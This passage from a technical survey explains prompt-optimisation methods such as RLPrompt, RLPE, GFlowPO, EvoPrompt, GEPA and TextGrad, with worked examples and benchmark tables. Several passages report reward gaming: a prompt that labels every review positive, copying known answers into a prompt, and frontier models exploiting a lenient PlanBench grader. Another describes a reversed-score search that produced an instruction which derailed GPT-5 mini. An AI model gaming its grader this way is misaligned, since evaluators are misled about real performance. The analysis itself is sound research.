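where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A prompt whose reward is 1 higher is then 2.7 times as likely. The policy goes on trying several good prompts instead of settling on one, and the scale of the reward determines how strongly it prefers the best. Deng and colleagues multiplied their classification rewards by 5 to strengthen that preference.

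### Making the reward usable

Raw rewards can be a misleading training signal when some inputs are easier than others. Deng and colleagues encountered this problem in style transfer, where the target model rewrites a negative review as a positive one. The reward combines how well the rewrite preserves the content with how positive it sounds. Some sentences need only one word changed, so almost any prompt scores well on them.

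Suppose the policy draws four prompts for an easy sentence and four for a hard one, with these rewards:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, reward | 70 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Easy sentence, normalised | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Hard sentence, reward | 28 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Hard sentence, normalised | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | +1.41 |

The worst prompt for the easy sentence earns more than twice the raw reward of the best prompt for the hard one. RLPrompt therefore subtracts the mean reward for each sentence and divides by the standard deviation, which is 7.07 for the easy sentence and 1.41 for the hard one, so that each prompt is compared only with others for the same sentence. However, a spread of 4 points then counts as much as a spread of 20, even if the 4 points are noise. In five runs with distilGPT-2 as the target, normalised rewards gave better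 and steadier results. Without normalisation, training collapsed easily until Deng and colleagues retuned the reward scale.

A policy can also raise its reward without making the target model any better at the task. Suppose the task is to label film reviews, half of them positive, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to the right label. A prompt that leads the model to assign 0.40 to "great" and 0.02 to "terrible" for every review earns an average reward of 0.21, even though the model labels every review positive. Another prompt might lead the model to classify every review correctly, with 0.15 on the right label and 0.05 on the wrong one, but its reward would be only 0.15.

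RLPrompt's classification reward starts instead from the gap $g$ between the probability of the right label and that of its strongest rival, and weights right and wrong answers differently:

$$R = \begin{cases} 200\,g & \text{if } g > 0 \text{ (right answer)}\\ 180\,g & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The useful prompt now gets 20. The useless one gets 76 on positive reviews and −68.4 on negative ones, which averages 3.8. In this example, the useful prompt scores higher almost entirely because of the subtraction. The higher weight for right answers slightly helps the useless prompt, which would get 0 with equal weights. Deng and colleagues report that, over five runs on each of two datasets, the piecewise reward led to strong prompts more consistently than a reward that wasn't piecewise.

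### What RLPrompt achieved in 2022

These are average accuracies for RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class. The first group of tasks covers sentiment and news topics, and the second includes the 14-class encyclopedia task.

| Method | Seven main tasks | Four further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| Black-box tuning, 50 soft tokens | 74.7 | 64.6 |
| RLPrompt, 5 tokens | 75.8 | 68.0 |
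| Full tuning | 69.5 | 84.1 |

RLPrompt's five ordinary tokens did slightly better than black-box tuning's fifty optimised vectors. Every discrete prompt is also a continuous one, so the difference comes from the search, and partly from its budget. Black-box tuning could score 8,000 prompts, while RLPrompt could score 192,000, with 16 in each of its 12,000 steps. Full tuning stayed well ahead on the further tasks, several of which have many classes and therefore more training examples.

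Many of the winning prompts were ungrammatical. The string "imentariesariesaryary" scored 80% on news topics, against 77% for the handwritten template. Others made some sense, such as the single word "Absolutely" placed before the blank, which scored 91.7% on film reviews, compared with 82.8% for "It was".

Deng and colleagues took the gibberish as a sign that language models use prompts differently from people. To test how requiring readable prompts affects performance, they repeated the style-transfer search with GPT-2-xl, allowing only tokens that a GPT-2 model ranked among its 20 most likely continuations. This produced prompts such as "I love my life (", and the content-preservation score fell from 72.1 to 52.4. However, the best of three handwritten prompts, a plain request for a more positive rewrite, scored 62.3 on the combined measure of content, style and fluency, while RLPrompt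 averaged 61.4. The restricted search was limited to five-token prompts, which are too short for a sentence like that.

The prompts also worked on other models. Deng and colleagues learned two-token prompts for film reviews on each of seven models and tested every set on all seven. On RoBERTa-large, prompts learned on GPT-2-medium reached 90.5%, close to the 90.7% for its own prompts, and four of the six sets learned on other models beat the handwritten template. Prompts transferred less well to smaller models, and those from RoBERTa-large reached only 76.8% on a distilled version of RoBERTa. The GPT-2-medium prompts scored 82.1% on GPT-2-medium itself, so their higher score on RoBERTa-large is probably due as much to that model as to the prompts.

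### Separate distributions for each position, and a rerun

BDPL, which Shizhe Diao and colleagues also published in 2022, learns a separate table of token probabilities for each position in the prompt instead of training a policy network. It draws each token independently of the others. For a five-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, the tables would hold 250,000 numbers, far fewer than the weights RLPrompt trains.

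The drawback of independent tables is that they can't represent which tokens work well together. Suppose "A B" and "C D" are good prompts, but "A D" and "C B" are bad. RLPrompt's policy can learn to choose B after A and D after C. If BDPL gives A and C equal probability in the first position, and B and D equal probability in the second, half its draws are bad. It can avoid bad draws only by putting all the probability on one of the good prompts.

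In 2026, Cai and colleagues reran both methods on RoBERTa-large with the settings recommended in the original papers. The published scores in this table, including those for RLPrompt, come from the BDPL paper.

| Task | RLPrompt, published | RLPrompt, rerun | BDPL, published | BDPL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (F1) | 68.9 | 47.5 | 78.1 | 68.6 |
| QQP (F1) | 53.7 | 49.1 | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 5.0 | −1.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
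| SST-2 (accuracy) | 88.4 | 84.6 | 87.6 | 83.9 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 52.6 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 54.4 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 42.8 | 48.7 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 51.8 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 52.8 |

RLPrompt scored lower on five tasks and higher on two, while BDPL scored lower on six. Cai and colleagues explain RLPrompt's drop by its reward, which targets accuracy, while MRPC and QQP are measured by F1 and CoLA by a correlation. This explanation is plausible for MRPC, where always answering "yes" would give an F1 of about 81, but RLPrompt's reward gives almost no credit to a prompt that puts every input in one class. It doesn't explain the drops on SST-2 and QNLI, which are measured by accuracy. Cai and colleagues attribute BDPL's drop to its sensitivity to random seeds, which they did not try to select.

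RLPrompt now has three reported scores on film reviews with RoBERTa-large: 92.5% from Deng and colleagues with five tokens, 88.4% from the BDPL paper and 84.6% from the rerun. The templates and settings may differ, but the spread is as large as most of the differences between competing methods. Cai and colleagues used the published scores in their main comparison, the choice less favourable to their own method.

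### Training a model to write the whole prompt

Five tokens are too few to explain a task, so later methods use a complete language model as the policy. The actions are still tokens and the reward still comes at the end, but the policy can already write, so its first attempts are sensible instructions. It can also take input, such as a description of the task, before it writes.

A common way to train such a writer is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. From the same input, the writer produces a group of $G$ prompts, and the program scores each of them. The update uses each prompt's reward minus the group's mean reward:

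$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \text{update direction} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(p_i).$$

Suppose eight prompts get 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 7 questions right out of ten. The mean is 4, so the values of $A_i$, counted in questions, are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. Training makes the last two prompts more likely and the first three less likely. Without subtracting the mean, training would make even the prompt with 2 right answers more likely, because its reward is positive too. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the same normalisation that RLPrompt used in 2022. If all eight prompts score the same, the update from that group is zero.

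### RLPE: learning from the target model's mistakes

Several earlier prompt-writing models worked from a task description or labelled examples, without seeing how the target model behaved. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a writer that reads the target model's attempts. The writer was Qwen-3.5-9B, and the target was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort.

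Singhal and colleagues trained a separate prompt-writing model for each benchmark, with groups of eight and 12,800 prompts in all. The prompt writer is given ten traces, each containing a question, the target model's reasoning and reply, the verdict and the correct answer. It uses them to write one prompt for the entire benchmark. The target model then answers the same ten questions with the new prompt, and the reward is the share of correct answers. Malformed output gets a reward of −0.1.

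The writer could earn a perfect score under this reward by copying the ten correct answers into the prompt, which would not help on new questions. Singhal and colleagues report scores on new questions, averaged over ten prompts per writer, each produced from a different set of traces.

The three benchmarks were Enigmata, which contains logic puzzles; BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which contains difficult reasoning problems; and PlanBench, where the model plans how to restack blocks. The comparison included two frontier models as prompt writers and two prompt optimisers, GEPA and TextGrad. GEPA evolves written instructions, and TextGrad has a language model criticise a prompt and then revise it. Both optimisers used gpt-5.6-sol. All figures in this table are the target model's accuracy in per cent, and those in the first two rows are computed from the published gains.

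| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained (RLPE) | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| claude-opus-5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |
| GEPA | below RLPE | below RLPE | 50.8 |
| TextGrad | below RLPE | below RLPE | 51.5 |

Training more than doubled the prompt writer's gain over the baseline on all three benchmarks. On PlanBench, about 2 points of the difference between the trained and untrained writers came from one of the untrained writer's ten outputs, which was malformed and scored 0. Using a much stronger model as the writer helped less than one might expect. On Enigmata, prompts from claude-opus-5 scored only about a point higher than those from the untrained 9B model.

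The trained writer's lead over the frontier models on Enigmata and BBEH comes from practice. It had tried thousands of prompts on the same benchmark with the same target model, while gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 were given ten traces and wrote once. The comparison with GEPA and TextGrad is fairer, because they searched with the same training questions and also picked their final prompt on several hundred validation questions.

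Some of the gain may come from making the target model think longer. One of the trained writer's BBEH prompts instructs the model not to guess and to give every intermediate step. The target model ran at low reasoning effort, and Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks where a higher effort setting raises accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more. RLPE's gains were about that size, at 17 points on Enigmata and 12 on BBEH. An evaluator who can raise the effort setting might get much of the same improvement without search.

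### The PlanBench result

On PlanBench, RLPE scored 11.5 points below claude-opus-5 and also trailed both prompt optimisers. This is partly because the grader accepted any valid plan during training, however long. The frontier models inferred this from the traces and instructions, and many of their prompts told the target model to put every block on the table and rebuild from there, which always works but wastes moves. The Qwen-based prompt writers never found this strategy.

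Singhal and colleagues noticed this only after training, then switched the evaluation to a version of the task that accepts only the shortest plans and states this in the question. The switch lowered scores by 23.0 points for gpt-5.6-sol, 20.3 for claude-opus-5 and 15.9 for RLPE. Adding these points back gives scores of 78.4 for claude-opus-5, 66.5 for gpt-5.6-sol and 62.5 for RLPE under the rule RLPE trained on. RLPE beats gpt-5.6-sol on PlanBench only under the new rule. The new rule is a reasonable test of planning, but RLPE's training never rewarded short plans, so neither version gives a clean comparison.

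### How far the skill carries over

The writer trained on Enigmata also wrote prompts for five target models it had never worked with. They come with traces of each new model, so the writer could in principle adapt. These are the changes in accuracy compared with the baseline prompt:

| New target model | Mean of ten prompts | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 | not stated in the text |
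| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 | +8.5 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 | not stated in the text |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 | not stated in the text |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 | +2.8 |

Only the larger model from the same family as the original target gained much. The average effect on the other four ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive. The best-of-ten figures are higher, but they are inflated because the best of the ten was chosen on the same test questions used to score it.

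Singhal and colleagues also tested the prompt writers on a new benchmark, JustLogic, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The baseline prompt scored 48.4% and the untrained writer's prompts scored 50.0%. Prompts from the three trained writers scored between 53.0% and 54.4%, about level with claude-opus-5 (55.4%) but below TextGrad (58.4%), gpt-5.6-sol (59.6%) and GEPA (65.5%). Some general skill at writing prompts seems to carry over to the new benchmark, but the trained writers lose their lead over frontier models and optimisers.

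The evidence that the writer also learned to revise prompts is weaker than it looks. When every writer revised the same set of prompts, written by the untrained model, the trained writer improved them by 9.6 points on Enigmata, compared with 2.8 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.0 for claude-opus-5. But its revised prompts scored 49.9%, slightly below the 51.6% it gets when writing from scratch, so it may have replaced the old prompts with its usual ones rather than improving them. When the trained writer revised its own prompts, it gained less than 3 points on every benchmark.

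### Adding written critiques

A reward scores a prompt but doesn't explain what went wrong. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, added written critiques. Their writer was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and their target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. After each batch of prompts, another model compared the target model's wrong answers with the right ones and wrote the critiques. The program stored the batch's best prompts in an experience buffer with their rewards and critiques. The writer read a sample from the buffer before its next attempt, and GRPO updated the writer's weights as before.

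The buffer mainly made training faster. On Dyck Languages, where the model must find the first mistake in reasoning about nested brackets, training converged after 102 steps instead of 195, and accuracy was 91.3% instead of 88.7%. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, training took 75 steps instead of 180, and accuracy was 65.4% instead of 62.5%. With fewer than 50 test questions per task, these accuracy differences amount to about one question. The saving in steps also overstates the saving in compute, because the critiques require extra model calls.

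The gains over the starting prompts are much larger. Accuracy on Dyck Languages rose from 63.3% to 91.3%, while GEPA reached 79.2%. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 90.1%, and GEPA reached 67.5%, though that run did not use the buffer. Early in training, the Dyck prompts told the model to act as an expert, but later ones told it to distrust the reasoning it was given and work through the brackets itself.

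Sayana and colleagues also tested tool use, again without the buffer, on simplified customer-service tasks that supply all the details in the first message. Success on the retail tasks rose from 73.9% to 91.3%, while GEPA reached 82.6%. Those percentages match 17, 21 and 19 successes out of 23, so the lead over GEPA may be only two tasks.

The Dyck prompt optimised for Flash helped other Gemini models less. It raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80.0% and the smaller Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%. Flash scored below Pro with the baseline prompts, at 63.0%, but reached 91% with its optimised prompt, higher than Pro with either prompt.

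### Searching for many good prompts

A policy that only maximises reward tends to settle on one kind of prompt, and it may do so before it has found the best kind. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, instead trained a writer to draw prompts in proportion to their reward. The reward is

$$R(z) = \big(\epsilon + \text{number of training items right}\big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(z),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the reward above zero, and $p_{\text{ref}}(z)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. This second factor discourages gibberish. Training minimises

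$$\big(\log Z + \log p_\theta(z) - \log R(z)\big)^2,$$

which is zero when $p_\theta(z) = R(z)/Z$. Suppose there were only three prompts, all equally natural, with 12, 9 and 3 items right. The writer should draw them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. A reward maximiser would end up drawing only the first. Because mediocre prompts remain likely, the program keeps a record of the best ones it has found and takes the final prompt from there.

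This objective also lets training reuse stored prompts and their results without querying the target model again, because the equation has to hold for every prompt, no matter when the writer drew it. The policy gradient, however, is an average over prompts from the current policy, which old prompts no longer represent.

GFlowPO also shows the writer three earlier prompts before each attempt, two random ones from the store and one of the best. On ten text-generation tasks, this memory raised accuracy more than reusing old results did. Accuracy was 74.4% with neither, 75.2% with reuse alone, 78.0% with the memory alone and 80.2% with both.

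On six classification tasks with Gemma-7B as both writer and target, GFlowPO averaged 78.7%, compared with 76.0% for PRL, which trains its writer with GRPO, and 75.2% for GEPA. GFlowPO had only a small lead over GEPA on school-level arithmetic, at 94.2% against 93.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Cho and colleagues found that GEPA scored slightly higher, at 56.3% against 55.6%. All the target models had 11 billion weights or fewer, so these results provide little evidence about frontier models.

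### Choosing edits instead of words

A policy can also choose how to edit a prompt rather than write the prompt itself. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) trained a policy to choose whether to leave a programming task's description alone, mutate some of its words, or have a language model rewrite it. The target model then writes code, and the reward is the share of unit tests it passes, with penalties if the code passes none or fails to run.

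The headline scores count a problem as solved if any attempt passes all the tests, so they are better compared with a control that picks among the same three operations at random for ten attempts than with a single attempt. On the MBPP+ programming problems, with CodeT5+ as the target model, the trained policy solved 57.6% and random choice solved 31.1%. With DeepSeek-Coder, a stronger model, the figures were 85.5% and 79.1%. The evaluation ran the unit tests after every attempt and stopped at the first full pass, so the scores don't show whether one prompt works across a task. According to Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, the trained policy can also refine prompts without unit tests, but these scores don't measure that.

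## Evolution of written instructions

A language model can write and edit prompts without extra training. Evolutionary search over instructions keeps a population of prompts, has a language model reword and combine them, scores the new prompts on the target model and keeps the best. The search needs only the target model's answers. CMA-ES runs much the same loop over vectors, but it makes small changes by adding random numbers rather than by rewording.

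*GrIPS* (2022), an early method, starts from an instruction written for people and searches over edits to its phrases. It raised the average accuracy of InstructGPT models, an early family of instruction-following models from OpenAI, by up to 4.3 percentage points on eight classification tasks. But changing words independently of one another tends to spoil a sentence, so *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to make the edits.

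### One generation of EvoPrompt

Suppose the task is to label film reviews and the population has four prompts. The target model has already scored each of them on a development set:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| A. Classify the review as positive or negative. | 0.90 | 30% |
| B. Read the film review and decide whether the writer liked it. | 0.80 | 27% |
| C. Is this review good or bad? | 0.70 | 23% |
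| D. State the sentiment. | 0.60 | 20% |

EvoPrompt draws two parents, say A and B, with probability proportional to their scores. GPT-3.5 crosses them, which might give "Read the film review and classify it as positive or negative." It then mutates some of the wording, perhaps producing "Read the film review closely and label it positive or negative." The target model scores 0.92 with this new prompt. Three more pairs of parents produce prompts that score 0.75, 0.68 and 0.55. EvoPrompt ranks all eight prompts and keeps the top four, which score 0.92, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, so the population's average rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

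Most of the selection happens in this last step. The draw hardly favours good prompts when scores are close, so A is only one and a half times as likely as D to become a parent. When Guo and colleagues drew parents completely at random, accuracy on a five-class review task fell only from 49.9% to 48.7%.

A second version of EvoPrompt borrows from differential evolution, which makes a new vector by adding the scaled difference of two vectors to a third. To apply this to prompts, GPT-3.5 finds where two prompts differ, rewords only those parts and works them into the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with the prompt that may be replaced. GPT-3.5 leaves the text the two prompts share unchanged, on the theory that it probably helps. When GPT-3.5 could reword everything, accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.6% to 69.9%.

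In the experiments, each population had ten prompts and evolved for ten generations. The second version beat the handwritten instructions on six of seven classification tasks and tied on the other when the target was Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. Half of the total gain came from the subjectivity task, where the handwritten instruction scored 49.8%, no better than chance. The handwritten instruction for film reviews already scored 93.7%, and evolution added about one percentage point.

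Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues also published in 2023, evolved the mutation instructions along with the prompts. In EvoPrompt, the model that edits the prompts receives the surviving prompts but no information about the target model's errors, so its edits can't target those errors.

### GEPA, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, had the editing model read the target model's failures before rewriting the prompt. GEPA splits the available questions into feedback items, which it learns from, and selection items, which it uses to compare prompts. It scores the starting prompt on every selection item and then repeats these steps:

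1. Draw a parent from the pool of prompts.
2. Run the target model with the parent on three feedback items. Record its reasoning, its answers, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show all of this to the editing model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three items, and discard it unless it scores higher than its parent.
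5. Score a surviving prompt on every selection item and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection items.

The prompts grow a great deal during optimisation. One prompt, for writing a question-answering system's second search query, started as a single line naming the input and output fields and grew to about a page. The evolved version includes an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region.

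Step 4 uses little of the budget, but it lets through many rewrites that are no better than their parents. If a rewrite and its parent each answer correctly 60% of the time, and all the answers are independent, the rewrite will still beat its parent on three items about a third of the time. The full scoring in step 5 has to catch these cases, and it uses most of the budget. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) changes step 5 by letting a new prompt become a parent before its full scoring. *AdaGEPA* (2026) changes step 2 by choosing feedback items that target the parent's weaknesses instead of taking them at random.

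### Pareto selection

A greedy search would always revise the best prompt so far. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that is best on at least one selection item, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose there are three prompts and four items, scored 1 for a right answer:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
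| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A and B tie for the best score on items 1 and 2, A alone is best on item 3, and C alone is best on item 4. A scores at least as well as B on every item and better on item 3, so A dominates B, and GEPA stops using B as a parent. GEPA keeps C, even though it has the lowest average score, because something in it solves item 4. GEPA then picks a parent at random, with each remaining prompt's probability proportional to the number of items it leads. A leads three and C leads one, so A is the parent 75% of the time and C 25%.

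This rule can keep a poor prompt in the pool because of one lucky answer to a hard question, but with hundreds of selection items, GEPA would seldom draw that prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues tested Pareto selection on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Average accuracy was 48.8% with the starting prompts, 54.9% when the search always revised the best prompt and 61.3% with Pareto selection. Greedy search did better in *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which tested a simple optimiser that always revises the best prompt and shows the editing model four of that prompt's failures. With GPT-4.1 mini as the target, it matched or beat GEPA on five of seven tasks and came very close on a sixth. This optimiser scores every new prompt on all the search items, without a three-item filter. Its runs had at most seven rewrites, and Pareto selection may matter more in longer searches,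 where greedy search has time to get stuck.

### GEPA's results

The current version of the GEPA paper covers six tasks and two target models, each of which also edited its own prompts. HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from several documents, and HoVer requires finding all the documents that bear on a claim. IFBench tests whether a model obeys constraints on its output. PUPA tests whether a model can get help from an outside model without leaking private information. The other two tasks are mathematics tests. All figures are scores out of 100.

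| Task | Qwen3-8B, start | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, start | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 59.3 |
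| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

GEPA improved on the starting prompt on every benchmark, by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 mini. HotpotQA accounts for about two fifths of the GPT-4.1 mini average. Some of GEPA's leads over rival methods are tiny, such as those over TextGrad and GRPO on LiveBench-Math, which are each less than one question. Both models are small and date from 2025, so stronger models may not gain as much.

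The GRPO column reports results from training the target model's own weights with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing layers. In RLPE, GRPO instead trained the prompt writer. The result here therefore compares changing the prompt with changing the model, not evolution with reinforcement learning over prompts. RLPE's comparison with GEPA, which had mixed results, comes closer to the second comparison.

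Even the comparison of prompts with weights has limits. GEPA used far fewer rollouts per task (between 1,839 and 7,051) than GRPO (24,000). But Agrawal and colleagues themselves note that recent projects train with up to hundreds of thousands, so more training might have improved GRPO's results considerably. GRPO also learned from a score alone, while GEPA's editing model could use details such as which documents the system had failed to find. On AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, GRPO won by 6 points. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA left a similar gap in GEPA's favour on a version of HoVer.

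Prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B also transferred to GPT-4.1 mini. They raised its average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

The same search can make a model fail. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found an instruction that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The instruction still described the task correctly, but it mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the rules for formatting the answer. The model then ended most of its replies with the literal placeholder instead of an answer, so the drop in its score had nothing to do with mathematics.

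In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD chip, and GEPA's feedback included technical manual passages that matched the compiler's errors. With a single evolved prompt, the programs' average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4.3% to 26.9%. When GPT-4o looked up the manuals while writing, without GEPA, the average was 16.3%. The gain with GEPA is probably only partly elicitation, because the manuals may have supplied facts that GPT-4o didn't know.

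### Bayesian search over instructions and examples

The main alternative to evolving instructions is MIPROv2, which Krista Opsahl-Ong and colleagues published in 2024. It chooses instructions and worked examples together. In the setting Agrawal and colleagues used, MIPROv2 generates, for each prompt in a system, 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples taken from successful runs. A system with one prompt has 324 possible combinations, and a system with two has more than 100,000.

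MIPROv2 can't test every combination of candidate instructions and examples, so it uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which to try, as InstructZero does. Its statistical model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, favours options that are common among the high-scoring combinations and rare among the others. Because MIPROv2 writes all the candidates at the start, it can't add an instruction to address a new kind of mistake found during the search.

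With about the same number of rollouts, MIPROv2 gained 5.6 points on GPT-4.1 mini, less than half of GEPA's gain. Without worked examples, it gained 4.1 points. On PUPA, however, it scored higher with instructions alone (91.9) than with examples added (83.4). The examples also made its prompts up to nine times longer than GEPA's.

### Does written feedback work like a gradient?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that GEPA learns quickly because a written account of a mistake carries more information than a score. TextGrad, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes this idea further by treating the written account as a gradient. Ordinary training uses the chain rule,

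$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\hat{y}$ the model's output and $\theta$ its weights. In TextGrad $\theta$ is the prompt, and questions to a language model replace the derivatives. The first asks how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, which stands in for $\partial L/\partial\hat{y}$. The second asks how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. A final request has the model rewrite the prompt accordingly.

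If textual gradients were more than an analogy, training on wrong answers should ruin the prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025). They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on expert-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies) and arithmetic with made-up operators. Each run made ten updates, with three training questions per update. In some runs, every rewrite replaced the old prompt. In others, the program generated three rewrites at a time and accepted the best one only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

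Replacing the correct answers with wrong ones did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. Leaving out the answers significantly reduced accuracy only on Web of Lies without validation. The chain of three requests did significantly better than a single request to rewrite the prompt in only one of six comparisons, also on Web of Lies without validation.

The strength of these null results depends on the number of runs. Without validation, Melcer and colleagues had 30 runs per setting, so each test of wrong answers had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, defined as a drop of 0.8 standard deviations between runs. The chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation would be less than 40%. With validation, they had only five runs per setting and a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large damage from wrong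 answers when every rewrite is accepted, but very weak evidence about searches that validate their prompts, as GEPA does.

Other results support the same conclusion. Melcer and colleagues trained for 100 updates on 30 questions, long enough for gradient descent to start memorising them. Accuracy on those questions was no higher after ten passes than after one, and prompts trained on wrong answers never learned to elicit those answers. When a model was asked to improve the prompt without seeing any questions, its rewrites did significantly better than the starting prompt on science and arithmetic. Feedback still improved results further, clearly so on arithmetic.

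The most likely explanation is that feedback mostly produces general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. Producing such advice doesn't require correct labels. One successful prompt for Web of Lies falsely stated that the puzzles always have definite answers, although "unknown" is sometimes right. The false rule raised Claude's score because Claude had been giving up and answering "unknown" too often.

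### When feedback contains facts

Feedback matters much more when the starting prompt leaves out something the target model needs to know. Yang and Shi built tasks of this kind, such as sorting support tickets into queues whose names appear only in the corrections. They also varied whether each rewrite started from the original prompt or from the best one so far. These are average accuracies with GPT-4.1 mini on five tasks, two of which evolve a short program instead of a prompt:

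| What the editing model sees | Always revises the original | Revises the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 34.1 | not run |
| First four failures | 50.6 | 94.3 |
| Summary of all failures | 72.3 | 92.1 |

Feedback helps in the first column, but accumulating revisions helps more. The original prompt produces the same four failures every time. Once a revised prompt has fixed those, the next four failures are new, and over a whole run the editing model receives between 46% and 86% of the search items. This is also why a summary of all the failures helps in the first two rounds but gives no advantage by the fourth. Yang and Shi did not test accumulated revisions without feedback, so the table can't show how much revision alone would help.

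A more realistic test used bank customers' queries, which the model had to sort into 12 categories. The starting prompt didn't name the categories, and without feedback the model scored 0%. Revising the best prompt using four failures per round gave 37.2% accuracy, while GEPA reached 66.4%. The difference seemed to come from one line in GEPA's request, an instruction for the editing model to copy task-specific facts into the prompt. When Yang and Shi added a similar sentence to their own request, accuracy rose to 85.6%, and the final prompts named an average of 11.7 of the 12 categories, up from 5.6.

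The sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2% on a translation task where the starting prompt already listed the possible answers. So written feedback can produce large gains when it supplies missing facts. But a gain from learning category names mostly shows that the first prompt was incomplete, and is weak evidence of a hidden ability.

### Letting an agent run the search

GEPA uses fixed rules to decide which prompt to revise and when to validate it. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to a language model with tools. Their agent can run the target model on any training questions, analyse the results in Python, keep notes and ask for a validation score. They show it only the overall validation score to discourage it from fitting the prompt to individual questions.

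Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both the agent and GEPA's editing model. The two methods had the same number of calls to the target model, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Task (target model) | Start | GEPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic (Llama-3.1-8B) | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HotpotQA (GPT-4.1 mini) | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
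| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks (GPT-5) | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

The agent did best on all four tasks, but its lead is large only on Terminal-Bench. On AIME-2025, it led by two answers out of 150 per run. The agent can also do far more thinking between calls to the target model, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

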